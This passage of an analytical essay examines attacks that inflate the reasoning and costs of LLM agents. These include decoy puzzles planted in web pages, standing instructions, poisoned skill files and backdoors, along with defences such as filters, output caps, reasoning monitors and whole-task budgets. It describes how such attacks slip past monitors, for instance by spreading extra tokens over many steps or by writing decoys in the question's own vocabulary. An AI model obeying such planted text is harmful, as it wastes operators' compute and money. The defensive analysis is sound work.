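The puzzle and the standing instruction add a similar number of tokens to the short task. In the long task, the puzzle still adds 9,000 tokens, while the standing instruction adds 56,400.

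More generally, take a task of T steps that normally uses r reasoning tokens per step. A puzzle that takes D tokens multiplies the total by

1 + D / (T × r).

An instruction that multiplies reasoning by k from step τ onwards multiplies the total by

1 + (k − 1) × (T − τ + 1) / T.

As the task gets longer, the puzzle's factor falls towards 1 and the instruction's factor rises towards k. With the numbers above, the instruction's factor overtakes the puzzle's at 11 steps.

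Short tasks therefore make it hard to tell the puzzle's effect from the instruction's. In the ten-step task, OTora's average inflation factor, which is measured from the payload onward, would be 5.3 for the puzzle and 5 for the instruction. In the fifty-step task, it would be 1.6 for the puzzle and 5 for the instruction. OTora's own tests probably used short tasks, judging by the benchmarks it drew them from.

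The argument also applies only to a single puzzle. Even if each puzzle added 9,000 reasoning tokens to only one step, an agent that read a new puzzle at every fifth step of a fifty-step task would use 105,000 reasoning tokens, seven times the normal number.

### Whether the work ends within one response

A Sudoku or a Markov decision process has a definite end, and models sometimes give up on one that looks too long. DeepSeek's web chat eventually stopped working on even the impossible word puzzles in the ReasoningBomb tests.

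If the model doesn't stop by itself, the token limit stops it. Zhou and colleagues rely on this limit when they call OverThink a single-turn attack. But the limit only caps the tokens used in one step, and it may be high enough for that step to account for most of the tokens in the whole task. A step that used all 16,384 tokens allowed in their experiments would raise the total for the ten-step task to 6.4 times normal. With GPT-6 Astra's limit of 128,000 tokens, one step could raise it to 44 times normal.

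A response that reaches the limit may also leave the puzzle unfinished. When a response runs out of tokens soon after a tool call, developers can continue it by sending the unfinished turn back with a new user message, according to Anthropic. An agent that does this automatically might return to the puzzle in its next response. The limit would then spread the work over several steps instead of ending it.

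Agents with tools can also spread the work by writing a program that solves the puzzle. Kumar and colleagues print part of the reasoning of OpenCode, one of their coding agents, when a user asked for a blackjack game and the skill file contained a Markov decision process. The agent normally used 215 reasoning tokens on this request, but under attack it used 9,693, about 45 times as many. It started working through the recorded runs by hand, then decided that a Python script would be more reliable.

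Solving the puzzle with a script replaces one long piece of reasoning with several actions. The agent has to write the script, run it and read the result, which may take three steps instead of one. Each step may need little reasoning, but it requires another model call that processes the history again. In the blackjack example, the agent planned to put the calculation and the game into the same script, so it may have avoided extra steps. Kumar and colleagues do not report how many steps the coding agents took.

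### Whether later steps stay normal

The planted text stays in the agent's history after the model solves the puzzle, so the model reads it again at every later step. Whether the model starts on the puzzle again probably depends on whether the history also shows that the puzzle has been solved.

An agent that writes out its thoughts, as in ReAct, leaves the solution in the history. A reasoning model may not, because OverThink's decoys tell it to keep the puzzle out of its reply. If the reasoning drops out of the context, the history contains the puzzle and an instruction to solve it but almost no sign that the model has done so. A user who asked three follow-up questions about the same page might cause the model to solve the puzzle four times, using 36,000 tokens instead of 9,000. OverThink's question-answering tests used single questions, so they could not show whether this happens.

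The same thing could happen mid-task if the application switches models. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a guide for developers, each Claude model can read the reasoning of only some other models. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read Claude Fable 5.1's, for example, so if an application switches from Fable to Opus, Opus continues without Fable's earlier reasoning but would still see the planted page.

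Some decoys also give the agent a reason to come back to the result. In the coding tests, Kumar and colleagues told the agent to invert the colours, change a shape or alter another small feature of the finished program depending on the puzzle's solution. The agent needs the solution when it writes the program, perhaps several steps after reading the puzzle, and may check the calculation again then. Kumar and colleagues also raise the concern that overthinking attacks can prolong or restart repeated stages of an agent's work, such as inspecting files, running code and revising it, but they did not measure this.

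Planted text can change later steps without containing an explicit instruction. In *Reasoning-Style Poisoning of LLM Agents via Stealthy Style Transfer*, Zhou and Wang (2025) used a language model to rewrite the documents that agents retrieved so that true facts sounded doubtful. One document gave the film director Scott Derrickson's correct date of birth but added that the primary records were fragmentary and the date needed cross-checking. The agent kept trying to verify the date, and its token use rose by 109%. Across the experiments, the number of reasoning steps rose by up to 4.4 times.

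According to Zhou and Wang, this happens because a model that reads hesitant text imitates the hesitation in its own reasoning. When they tested the opposite style, with documents that presented everything as settled, agents tended to stop too early. The tests covered three kinds of agent, including ReAct agents limited to ten steps.

Unlike these documents, a puzzle does not cast doubt on facts the agent needs, so it gives the agent less reason to search again. But a model's reasoning about a puzzle often contains many second thoughts and checks. One hypothesis is that if this reasoning stays in the context, the model might imitate it at the next step, and the puzzle would then indirectly lengthen later reasoning.

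### How long the reasoning stays in the context

The provider's rules determine whether a model can see its earlier reasoning, and they treat tool calls differently from new messages. Anthropic counts everything from the user's message to the model's final reply as one turn, including any tool calls, and requires developers to pass the reasoning back throughout that turn.

OpenAI's older guide, *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, gives a similar rule for tool calls. For GPT-5.6 and later, OpenRouter, which connects developers to many companies' models, lists a setting that makes available the reasoning from either all turns or only the current one. Fireworks AI, which hosts open models, describes models that keep their reasoning between tool calls but start the next turn without it.

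| Models | Between tool calls in one turn | After the user's next message |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models | Reasoning stays | Reasoning stays |
| Earlier Claude models | Reasoning stays | Reasoning drops out |
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Reasoning stays if the developer passes it back | Reasoning drops out |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and later | Reasoning stays if the developer passes it back | Depends on the setting |
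| Open models that reason between tool calls, on Fireworks AI | Reasoning stays if the developer passes it back | Reasoning drops out |

An agent usually carries out a user's request within one turn, so its reasoning about the puzzle normally stays in the context for the rest of the task. The model then has a record that it has already dealt with the puzzle. It is more likely to solve the puzzle again when the user sends another message and the earlier reasoning is no longer in the context.

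### What it costs to keep the reasoning

When earlier reasoning stays in the context, the operator pays for it again as input. Anthropic charges for it as it does for the rest of the conversation. OpenAI charges for all the earlier input in a chain of responses at each new call, even when the developer sends only a reference to the previous response, according to its *conversation state* guide.

At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the 9,000 tokens of reasoning about the puzzle cost 45 cents to generate, plus 9 cents each time they are reread in a later step. In the ten-step task, six later steps add 54 cents, which is more than the reasoning itself cost. In the fifty-step task, 46 later steps add $4.14, about nine times the cost of the reasoning.

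Caching reduces these amounts because providers can store the unchanged beginning of a conversation and charge less to read it again. If cached input cost a tenth of the normal price, rereading would add about 5 cents to the short task and 41 cents to the long one. Even then, almost half of the puzzle's total cost in the long task would come from steps when the model was not working on it.

The effect on waiting time is smaller, because models read text much faster than they write it. Long reasoning also takes up space in the context window. Spending 9,000 tokens on a puzzle would rarely matter, but reasoning that came close to a 128,000-token limit could leave too little room for the rest of a long task.

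Removing the reasoning has drawbacks too. Anthropic's *Context editing* guide describes how developers can clear old reasoning, but this invalidates the cache from the point of clearing, so the next call has to process the history after that point again. If a developer deletes injected text from the history, Anthropic also tells them to delete all the reasoning that came after it. The agent then loses its useful reasoning along with its work on the puzzle.

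### Attacks that lengthen the interaction itself

Several other attacks add steps to an interaction or make every step longer.

The malicious tool that Zhou and colleagues built returns its result only after the agent has made a set number of calls. Each call must include a long list, and if the agent shortens it, the tool requests the list again and does not count the call. An agent can skip a puzzle and carry on, but it cannot get the result it needs from this tool without making the extra calls. The largest increase was for Mistral Large, which went from 87 output tokens per query to 57,255 (658×). Given the limit on each response, that must have taken at least four responses. The smallest increase across the six models and two sets of tasks was 65.5×.

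LoopTrap plants false signs that a task is unfinished, so the agent keeps working on something it has already done. Each new step can end with the same mistaken decision to continue. A puzzle, by contrast, doesn't affect the agent's judgement about the original task.

OverServe, the attack by Yu and colleagues, makes the agent wait for a condition that may never come true. In one example, a user asks the agent to create a channel for a team and to confirm that the staff directory has finished synchronising. A tool supplied by the attacker truthfully reports that updates are still arriving, so the agent keeps checking after creating the channel. When no updates are arriving, the agent stops normally. The largest increase in requests was almost 94-fold. More reasoning cannot resolve the condition, because it depends on events outside the agent.

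SkillBloat builds extra work into the instructions for the user's task. The skill files that Zheng and Chen rewrote can call for extra checks, retries, and a summary that grows as the task proceeds. The growing summary lengthens the input to later steps, even if those steps involve no more reasoning. Because these instructions describe how to carry out the task, they can affect every stage of it, unlike a puzzle, which is separate from the task.

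*Asking Forever* (Coalson, Fang and Hong, 2026) describes an attack that adds steps involving the user, by altering a model so that it keeps asking clarifying questions instead of answering. In conversations with a simulated user, the number of turns rose by up to 9.9×, output tokens by up to 6.4× and input tokens by up to 200×. Input grew most because the model rereads the whole conversation at every turn. If each exchange adds 100 tokens, the model reads 100 + 200 + … + 1,000 = 5,500 tokens over ten turns, 55 times as many as in one turn. The strongest version adjusted the model's internal state during the conversation, but permanent changes to as few as 0.03% of its parameters still produced up to 9.2× as many turns. Each response looked ordinary, so a limit on response length would not help.

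### What step-by-step data would show

The claim that a puzzle slows only one step is inferred from how agents work, not measured. OverThink's question-answering tests end after one response, its coding tests report totals for whole runs, and OTora reports averages. Zhou and colleagues built a multi-turn version of OverThink to compare with their own attack, but they also delayed the tool's real output, so the comparison does not isolate the puzzle's effect.

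Li and colleagues offer one piece of indirect evidence about how extra reasoning spreads over steps. They tested a monitor that stops an agent if any step uses many more tokens than normal. With the threshold at 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the attacks that escaped detection still had an average inflation factor of 9.2×. Li and colleagues attribute this to the standing instruction, which they say spreads the extra reasoning over several steps instead of concentrating it in one.

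Their explanation does not fit the numbers well. If the extra reasoning were spread evenly, every step would be about nine times its normal length. Assuming steps normally have similar average lengths, a step that long could pass the monitor only if the standard deviation of step length were more than five times the mean. Step lengths may have varied that much, or the inflation may have been largest at steps that normally use very few tokens. The result does not show how the extra reasoning was distributed. It also comes from a payload that combined a puzzle with a standing instruction.

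The data to answer this question may already exist. OTora's score averages the inflation factor of each step, so Li and colleagues must have calculated those factors. Publishing them for the puzzle-only decoys and for the persistent payload would show whether the later steps returned to normal.

A dedicated experiment could use tasks of about fifty steps and place one of four texts on a page that the agent reads early: harmless text, a puzzle, a standing instruction, or both a puzzle and an instruction. All four should be about the same length, since a longer history might itself affect the reasoning. For every call, the researchers would record the reasoning tokens, visible output and input, and note when the agent first read the page. They could then calculate

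later share = extra reasoning after that step / all extra reasoning from that step onwards.

A puzzle that affects only one step would add no tokens after that step. In the fifty-step example, 55,200 of the standing instruction's 56,400 extra tokens, or 98%, come after step 4. The researchers would also need to count the steps, since an agent that wrote a script might use little extra reasoning but make several more calls.

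The experiment would not need to be very large. If the amount of reasoning at each step varied independently, with a standard deviation equal to its mean, fifty runs with the puzzle and fifty with the harmless text would be enough to measure any change in the later steps' reasoning to within about 6%. Steps in the same run are probably related, so the real margin would be wider, but a lasting fivefold increase would still be obvious.

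The runs should also include follow-up questions about the same page, on models that keep their earlier reasoning and on models that drop it. I suspect that a puzzle mostly affects one step within a single request, and that a model is most likely to solve it again if it has lost its earlier reasoning and gets a follow-up question.

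## Defences and what they cost

An operator can intervene before the model reads a poisoned page, while it reasons, or between the steps of an agent's task. The defences tested so far either miss some attacks or interfere with ordinary requests. Even a little interference matters, because most requests are ordinary.

### Checking the input

Many applications screen incoming text with a safety classifier, a model that flags harmful or manipulative content. Kumar and colleagues tried OverThink's generic decoy on three classifiers, Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard, and none flagged it. In *RecurGuard*, Aziz and Kibria (2026) tested a later, compressed version of Llama Guard, which flagged none of the 50 clean prompts and none of the 50 that contained a decoy.

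These classifiers look for forbidden content, strange strings of characters and other familiar signs of an attack. A logic puzzle beside a factual question has none of these signs. Kumar and colleagues expect that a detector for puzzles that don't belong in the surrounding text would catch their decoy. Such a detector would not help against ReasoningBomb, where the puzzle is the user's whole question.

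For that attack, Liu and colleagues propose that providers keep a database of prompts that have already caused long reasoning, along with the model's internal state after reading each one. This defence is suited to repetitive prompts, like those from the version of ReasoningBomb with the shortest puzzles. But the stored state saves only the work of reading the prompt, which is trivial when a 60-token puzzle leads to a response of about 17,000 tokens. The database would save much more if the provider limited the response whenever a prompt matched an entry. Liu and colleagues also suggest that providers generate such puzzles themselves and train their models to resist them.

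### Filtering and rewriting retrieved text

An application can also clean up a web page before passing it to the reasoning model. Kumar and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on MuSR's stories. In the first, GPT-4o kept only the text relevant to the question. The second paraphrased the text, which might break up a puzzle while keeping the facts.

| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy | Contextual correctness |
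|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% | 100% |
| None | Generic | 3,710 | 100% | 100% |
| Filtering | Generic | 3,030 | 0% | 0% |
| Filtering | Context-specific | 450 | 30% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 250 | 50% | 100% |
| Paraphrasing | Context-specific | 820 | 40% | 100% |

The sample was probably tiny, since every accuracy is a multiple of 10% and adding a decoy supposedly raised accuracy from 60% to 100%. The paper's text also doesn't match its table. The text reports an accuracy of 40% after filtering out the context-specific decoy, but the table shows 30%, which fits the text's description of the loss as roughly half. The paper calls the increase in reasoning that remained after paraphrasing "substantial", but the table shows a factor of 1.5, or 280 extra tokens.

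The strangest result came from filtering the generic decoy, which should have been the easiest to remove. Reasoning stayed nearly as long as before, and every answer was wrong and contained only decoy material. GPT-4o, which did the filtering, may have followed the planted claim that the puzzle was essential to the question, and so kept the puzzle and removed the story. A filter that is itself a language model can be misled by the same injection. Filtering did remove the context-specific decoy, but that decoy was tied to facts the model needed, and the filter probably removed some of those too.

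Paraphrasing also costs money on every request. At GPT-6 Astra's output price, rewriting a 7,000-token Wikipedia article would cost 35 cents, slightly more than the cost of the extra reasoning that OverThink's decoy caused on an average FreshQA question. A cheaper model would reduce this, but the operator would still pay to rewrite pages that contain no decoy.

In the OTora study, Li and colleagues measured the trade-off in more detail on 50 shopping tasks, using LLaMA-3.1-70B and the persistent payload. A program scored each fetched text from 0 to 1 for relevance and discarded any that fell below a threshold.

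| Relevance threshold | Attack success | Inflation factor | Time per attacked task | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 87% | 9.7× | 325 s | 95% |
| 0.3 | 78% | 8.9× | 290 s | 89% |
| 0.5 | 68% | 7.8× | 255 s | 81% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 6.3× | 205 s | 64% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 4.1× | 135 s | 41% |

At 0.7, the filter prevented fewer than half of the successful attacks and made the agent fail about a third of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. If the agent encountered a poisoned page in one task out of 100, the filter would cause nearly 80 ordinary tasks to fail for every attack it prevented.

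Li and colleagues attribute this to the attacker writing the payload to look like part of the shopping task. A Sudoku unrelated to shopping would presumably score lower and be easier to remove, but they did not test one.

### Limits on reasoning

A hard cap on output doesn't depend on recognising an attack, which Gu and colleagues see as its main advantage over a detector. An attacker can keep adjusting a puzzle until a detector misses it, but the cap still limits the response. However, the cap may also cut short answers to legitimate users' hard questions, and the operator has to choose it without knowing how hard the next question will be.

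Gu and colleagues rank the ways of controlling reasoning length by the strength of their guarantees. Only a limit enforced while the model runs sets a definite maximum. Methods that stop when a statistical rule suggests that more reasoning won't help rank second, followed by models trained to reason briefly and then prompts that ask for brevity. The methods with weaker guarantees can work well on ordinary questions. CoT-Valve, for example, cut reasoning on school mathematics from 741 tokens to 225 while losing less than 0.2% in accuracy. But it is unclear how well they would work against an attacker, and instructions to be concise had no effect on the Deadlock backdoor.

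A cap also has to limit the right thing. Gu and colleagues distinguish an admission cap, which limits the work entering a computation-heavy stage, from an emission cap, which limits the results leaving it. Their main example is software that finds objects in camera images. It proposes many overlapping boxes, then compares them with each other to remove duplicates. The number of comparisons can grow with the square of the number of boxes, and several attacks slow the comparison stage by creating phantom boxes.

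In one test of four such attacks, a cap of ten on the final number of boxes reduced the count from 152–300 to 6–8. But the software applied the cap only after it had finished comparing boxes, so the comparisons took as much work as before. To reduce that work, the cap has to apply before the comparisons. A defence called TrackShield takes this approach in a later stage, which follows objects from frame to frame. It limits what enters the matching step, which cut the tracking time under attack from 140 milliseconds to 13.

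A cap on a language model's total output also limits its reasoning, because each token it generates takes one step of work. A cap on the visible answer alone would not limit reasoning, since the model could reason for 100,000 tokens and then reply in 20. Neither cap limits the work of reading a long input.

Operators can also lower the effort setting for easy questions. Kumar and colleagues suggest choosing the setting from the user's question alone, so that a poisoned page cannot influence the choice, but they did not test this. The question may not show how much work is needed. For example, "Who was the murderer?" is equally short whether the story is simple or complicated. The benefit would also be limited, because OverThink's decoy worked even at o1's lowest effort setting.

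### Sharing the server in slices

A provider can protect other users without shortening anyone's reasoning. In their ThinkTrap paper, Li and colleagues tested a scheduler that lets each request generate about 1,024 tokens before switching to another. This stopped a single prompt from monopolising the processors.

Suppose a server handles one request at a time, and a question that needs 800 tokens arrives just after an attack that will use 20,000. With slices, the question waits for 1,024 tokens instead of all 20,000. A user who really needs a 20,000-token answer waits longer, though, because the server may interrupt it 19 times to serve other people. The attack still uses all its tokens, so slicing doesn't reduce the bill.

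The same team tried cutting off responses that became repetitive. This helped little because ThinkTrap's outputs often aren't obviously repetitive. Checking every token also slowed the service.

### Reading the reasoning for unrelated work

A decoy puzzle is easier to recognise in the model's reasoning than in its reply, because the model has to work through it in the reasoning. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a smaller model could check the reasoning for decoys, though they note that models under pressure may write more cryptic reasoning.

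Aziz and Kibria built a monitor of this kind, also called RecurGuard, which needs only a small text-comparison model. It splits the reasoning into chunks of 64 words as the model writes them and measures how similar each chunk is in meaning to the user's question and to earlier chunks. The main signal is

progress = similarity to the question − highest similarity to any earlier chunk.

For example, a chunk of Sudoku work might have a similarity of 0.1 to a question about history and 0.9 to an earlier chunk of Sudoku work, which gives a progress signal of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. A chunk that introduces a new historical fact might score 0.5 and 0.6, which gives −0.1. RecurGuard stops the model if the progress signal stays below −0.738 for three chunks in a row and two other measures also indicate that the reasoning is repetitive. In tests with OverThink, the progress signal alone worked as well as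 all three measures together.

The table compares RecurGuard with two simpler checks on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small open model. The token-budget filter flags any response longer than 99% of a set of clean ones. The answer check flags responses whose meaning is too far from the question.

| Requests flagged | Token-budget filter | Answer check | RecurGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Attacks* | | | |
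| OverThink decoy | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Encoded characters | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Decoy on the question's topic | 94% | 38% | 21% |
| Filler close to the user's task | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| *Ordinary requests* | | | |
| Factual questions (SQuAD) | 1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 69% | 1% | 1% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| News summaries | 0% | 89% | 0% |

The token-budget filter wrongly flagged 69% of the programming tasks because its limit was based on short factual answers. RecurGuard's settings came from a mixture that included 30 of the 100 programming tasks in the table. A length limit based on programming tasks would probably have raised far fewer false alarms. The 69% rate shows that one limit cannot serve every kind of request, but separate limits for each kind could still work.

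The OverThink attacks in this test were also easier to detect than the original ones. The decoy was a Sudoku-style puzzle, and in 98% of runs the model ran out of tokens or gave no usable answer. When RecurGuard detected such a run, it saved about 92% of the output tokens. If the model solved a shorter puzzle and returned to the question, RecurGuard would have fewer tokens to save and might have less repetition to detect.

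Attackers who know how the monitor works can evade it. Aziz and Kibria wrote decoys in the vocabulary of the user's question, and about half evaded both RecurGuard and the answer check while multiplying output by 11.9. Filler that stayed close to the user's task went undetected every time but multiplied output by only 2.2, compared with 22.8 for the ordinary decoy. Aziz and Kibria argue that reasoning this close to the question tends to reach the answer and stop.

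RecurGuard also needs the raw reasoning, which OpenAI and Anthropic do not return. With the reasoning summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.5, it caught five of 30 attacks. It could not run with Claude Opus 4.7, which returned no reasoning text. In practice, only providers and people who host open models can use it. The answer check works without the reasoning and caught all 30 attacks on Sonnet, but only after the model had used the tokens. It would probably miss a decoy that left no trace in the reply.

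### One long step or many slightly longer ones

An operator who cannot read the reasoning can still count tokens. The OTora team's monitor stops the agent when a step exceeds the average length in clean runs by too many standard deviations. The team tested it with the same tasks, model and payload as in their filtering test.

| Threshold (standard deviations) | Attack success | Inflation factor | Clean tasks completed |
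|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 87% | 9.7× | 100% |
| 3 | 80% | 9.6× | 93% |
| 2 | 70% | 9.4× | 84% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 9.2× | 72% |
| 1 | 38% | 8.5× | 55% |

At 1.5 standard deviations, the monitor cut attack success from 87% to 58% but wrongly stopped 28% of clean tasks, partly because every step can trigger a false alarm. If each step had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would stop 5% of clean five-step tasks and 39% of clean fifty-step tasks.

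A puzzle that affects only one step should be much easier to catch. In the earlier example, a 9,000-token puzzle raised one step from 300 reasoning tokens to 9,300. If the standard deviation of a normal step were also 300 tokens, the long step would be 30 standard deviations above the average. The operator could catch it with a threshold of ten standard deviations, which would stop very few ordinary tasks. If an attacker spread the 9,000 tokens over the last 47 steps of a fifty-step task, each step would gain only about 190 tokens, or 0.6 standard deviations, and even the strictest threshold in the table would miss most of these steps.

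This is an inference, because Li and colleagues tested the monitor only with the persistent payload. They say this payload spreads its extra reasoning over several steps, but they give no figures for individual steps. The advantage would also shrink if an agent's ordinary work sometimes included very long steps, as a difficult programming task might.

Catching a long step after it ends does not recover the compute it used. A cap on the length of each response, set near the alarm threshold, would stop the model partway through the puzzle. The operator would not have to abandon the task. Li and colleagues mention switching to a more concise plan or asking the user for confirmation. If the problem is a puzzle on one page, the agent could also discard that page and repeat the step.

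### A budget for the whole task

Extra reasoning that is too small to notice in any single step can be detected in the total. In the fifty-step example, the last 47 steps would normally use 14,100 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 2,060 if the steps varied independently. An extra 9,000 tokens would put the total more than four standard deviations above the mean. A limit on each response cannot catch this, because an attacker can stay below it at every step.

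Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, tested limits that apply to the whole task. Before each new call to the model, the application running the agent checks the size of the prompt, how fast the history is growing, the scope for further tool calls and the total spent so far. These limits stopped all 41 recorded attacks when the researchers replayed them. In live tests, they blocked all ten attack sessions and let all 20 ordinary tasks finish.

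The attacks made tools return padded results, which the agent had to reread at every step, so the tests provide little evidence about long reasoning. The ordinary tasks had only four steps each, and even for tasks that short, 20 successes are compatible with a false-stop rate of up to about 14%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed limits can interrupt long work.

A check between calls also cannot stop a response already under way. An operator could prevent overspending by capping each response's length based on the money left in the budget. If $1 remained after the input was paid for, GPT-6 Astra could write at most 20,000 output tokens.

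Shortening the history leaves the model less to reread, but the way it is shortened affects whether agents can complete their tasks. When Zhang and colleagues deleted earlier tool results, agents completed only 2 of 12 tasks that depended on them. With the results compressed instead, agents completed 10 using one provider's model and 11 using another's. Compression might also shrink a planted puzzle that would otherwise stay in the history, though Zhang and colleagues did not test that.
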